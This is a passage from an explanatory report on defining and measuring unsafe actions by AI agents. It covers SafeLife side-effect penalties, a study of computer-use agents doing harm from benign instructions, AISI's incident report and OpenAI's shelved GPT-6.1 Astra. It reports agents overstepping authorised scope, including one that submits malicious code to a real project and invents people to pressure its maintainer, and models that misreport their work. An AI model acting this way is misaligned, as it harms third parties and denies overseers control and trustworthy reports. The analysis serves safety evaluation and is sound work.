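| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent destroys new growth to keep the board as it was at the start. As a result, the yellow cells get a score of 0.91, compared with about 0.1 from random variation alone. This is the same kind of interference that Krakovna and colleagues found in the Sushi world. The benchmark's official safety score leaves it out because it counts only green cells. By that score, the penalty makes the agent slightly safer, and the agent performs almost as well. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent looks almost perfectly safe because it does almost nothing.

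The penalty worked better on boards without spawners. At a weight of 1.0, disturbance of green cells fell from 0.27 to 0.19 in the removal task and from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task, while each task score fell by 0.06. Wainwright and Eckersley still call the safety performance quite poor. In a third task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 to about 7 per cent without making it any safer.

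The SafeLife paper says that nobody should train an agent on the official safety score, because the agent might learn to protect only green cells and still be careless with everything else. For the same reason, a good score in SafeLife is only indirect evidence of how safely an agent would behave in other settings.

In 2020, Turner and others tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Their agent had to preserve its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal. They reported that it avoided many side effects and still did its task, with modest overhead. This improved on penalising every changed square, though the test was still in a game.

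A tester could simulate a baseline for a copy of a computer, much as SafeLife does for a board, but not for the internet and its users. Recent tests of language-model agents have instead compared what the agent did with what somebody intended or permitted.

### Harmful results from harmless instructions

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The study counts a failure when all four of these conditions hold:

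- The agent departs from what the user intended, as far as a reader can tell from the instruction.
- Nothing in the instruction or the environment is malicious.
- The agent does something unsafe to data or to a computer system.
- The agent acts deliberately and does not merely slip.

In one example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access. The agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

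The fourth condition excludes plain mistakes. If an agent means to save a file but clicks "Delete" because it misjudges where the button is, the researchers do not count the loss. They expect more capable agents to make fewer such errors, and they want to measure failures that better skills alone may not fix. To distinguish mistakes from these failures, they read the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works, though they accept that this may not reflect how it actually chose. OpenAI's agent Operator provides no written reasoning, so they could judge it only by its actions.

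This condition is unclear in some cases. The agent that changed the login settings did so deliberately, but only because it misunderstood what the user wanted. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, such an agent could still be aligned, like the assistant who bought the wrong fruit. The study therefore distinguishes misunderstanding the user from clicking the wrong button, though both are kinds of mistake.

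*ADEPTS*, a framework for designing agents (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), includes harm that comes from an agent's "initiative or incompetency". A user who loses a file is equally badly off either way, so this wording suits someone deciding whether to give an agent access to her files. The narrower definition is more useful to researchers who study why agents misjudge what people want.

The test began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer jobs. A language model produced 361 starting points, each pairing a slightly reworded instruction with a harm that might plausibly follow. An agent carried out the instruction. If it did no harm, a model reworded the instruction and the agent tried again, up to ten times in all. Other models checked that each version still read like an ordinary, harmless request. The table shows how many starting points eventually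 led to a failure, according to an automatic judge.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

The judge rated the damage as high or critical for between 9 and 15 per cent of the starting points.

These percentages do not measure how often the agents do harm in ordinary use, because each starting point allowed up to ten attempts and the instructions changed in response to earlier ones. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Five runs are too few to show that the change in wording caused all the later harm. An agent that did harm in 10 per cent of runs, however the user worded the task, would have a 59 per cent chance of doing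 none in five runs, and then a 65 per cent chance of doing harm at least once in ten more.

A second experiment is easier to interpret because the wording stayed fixed. The researchers took 117 instructions that had led to confirmed failures and ran each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 per cent of the instructions led to a failure in at least one of the three runs. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of harm on every run would have failed at least once on 27 per cent of them. The wording therefore probably matters, and the researchers found recurring patterns, such as vague requests to clean up that led agents to delete too much.

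Three researchers reviewed a sample of the automatic judge's findings and, by majority vote, confirmed about 80 per cent of its findings of harm and 98 per cent of its findings of no harm. In one set of high-risk operating-system tasks, the judge found failures by Claude 4.5 Opus from 93 per cent of the starting points, but the reviewers confirmed only 57 per cent. To confirm a finding of harm, they had to agree with the judge's account of the harm, the user's intention and the agent's reasoning, which are hard to determine even from a full recording.

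### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a different definition when one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026, it tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. The agents could also reach the real internet, and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found 19 actions "beyond the scope of the testing parameters" in 10 of the runs.

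In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so neither 19 nor 10 is the number of separate incidents. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, dividing 10 by 122 does not reliably estimate how often a fresh agent would do the same. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

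Counting harm would have given a very different result. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though some actions had limited effects, and none of the 19 would come near the thresholds in RobotCorp's safety case. A measure of side effects would have counted the fake accounts and messages as changes to the world. But the main reason for concern was what the agent had tried to do, and AISI thought it had come close to succeeding in several cases.

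AISI's definition was also hard to apply because AISI was comparing the agents' actions with a scope that the testers had only partly stated. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits.

The verdict still seems right, because the testers were not the only people whose permission mattered. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and the maintainer had never agreed to take part. An agent can lack the permission of the people it affects even when its user has said nothing about them.

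In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attempts even after repeated messages that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The agent often acknowledged that it might do harm, but in its reasoning it also frequently treated real targets as simulated.

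Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. These figures measure what each model does after reaching that point, not how often it gets there. Whether the agent thought the project was real matters a great deal for a definition based on its aims. Someone who counts unauthorised actions does not need to know, because the agent had no permission to attack the project in either case.

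### Authorised scope at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also given users inaccurate accounts of its work.

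OpenAI calls the first problem "scope authorization". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes two kinds of behaviour under this heading. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. A tester can count the first kind from a log if somebody has specified when the agent must ask. To count the second, the tester must also judge when using a tool or service could be unsafe, so the category mixes permission with risk.

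The press accounts don't include rates or the number of tests OpenAI ran, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models in AISI's report or tell how far it fell short.

The model had improved in another respect, since it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. OpenAI calls stopping early "model laziness", and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. An agent that stopped to ask at every obstacle would never exceed its authorisation but would be nearly useless, much like the SafeLife agent with the highest penalty. A count of violations therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much work the agent completed.

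If an agent misreports what it has done, testers cannot use its summary to check whether it stayed within its permissions, so they need a log that the agent cannot alter.

An earlier OpenAI incident shows that checking for a violation can be simple when the limit is explicit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during training on 20 September. A monitoring system flagged it after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. One record of the connection was enough to show a violation, without checking whether anyone was worse off.

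Mint also reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had already released, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. Testers can count unauthorised attacks in a simulation directly, but no real person loses anything there, so to measure harm they would have to estimate what the same attacks would have done outside it.

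### Unauthorised action as a working definition

D'Oro and colleagues want an agent to act within the permissions its user has granted and the constraints its designer enforces. One can turn this into a definition. Write hₜ for everything that has happened before step t, and A(hₜ) for the set of actions that the agent may take at that point. A run contains an unauthorised action if, at some step t,

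*aₜ is not in A(hₜ)*

where aₜ is the action that the agent takes. This is a safety property, so a tester can check it from a recording alone.

That advantage depends on someone having written down A(hₜ). OpenAI had done so for the agent that was supposed to stay offline. AISI had to work out part of it afterwards, and the computer-use study had to infer what the user wanted from a sentence or two. The less completely the permissions are specified, the more this definition depends on the judgements about intention and harm that it was meant to avoid.

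The table compares the definition with harm and side effects in five cases.

| Case | Unauthorised? | Harm? | Side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a folder its user had put off limits, and changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| The agent sets up a restricted account and turns on password login for the whole machine, but nobody breaks in | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent clicks "Delete" instead of "Save" and destroys the user's only copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
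| The agent deletes a shared folder on the user's orders, and a colleague loses her only copy | No, if the user may delete it | Yes | No |
| The agent prescribes a permitted dose, and the patient does worse than she would have done untreated | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two cases, the agent has done no harm yet, but a tester would want to know about them. The open folder might have contained medical records, and someone might have used the weaker login to break in. Counting unauthorised actions can give a warning before any harm occurs.

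The last two cases show the main weakness of the definition, which is that it misses harm caused by authorised actions. If a doctor has approved every dose up to 20 mg, an agent that prescribes 19.3 mg and one that prescribes 17.3 mg both have perfect records, although the first does more expected harm. If the delivery robot's instructions allow it to use the whole floor, it can break the neighbour's vase without taking an unauthorised action.

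A company can also improve its agent's record by granting more permissions. If it gives the agent access to every file and account, most violations disappear, although the agent behaves as it did before. Restricting permissions would make a harmless agent look dangerous. Two violation rates are therefore comparable only if the agents worked under the same permissions on similar tasks.

Counting unauthorised actions is still the most practical way to monitor every run, because a program can check a log against written permissions as the agent works. Assessing harm takes longer, so testers may have to limit it to a sample of runs. That sample should include runs without any violation, since the cases of the colleague's folder and the patient's dose involved none.
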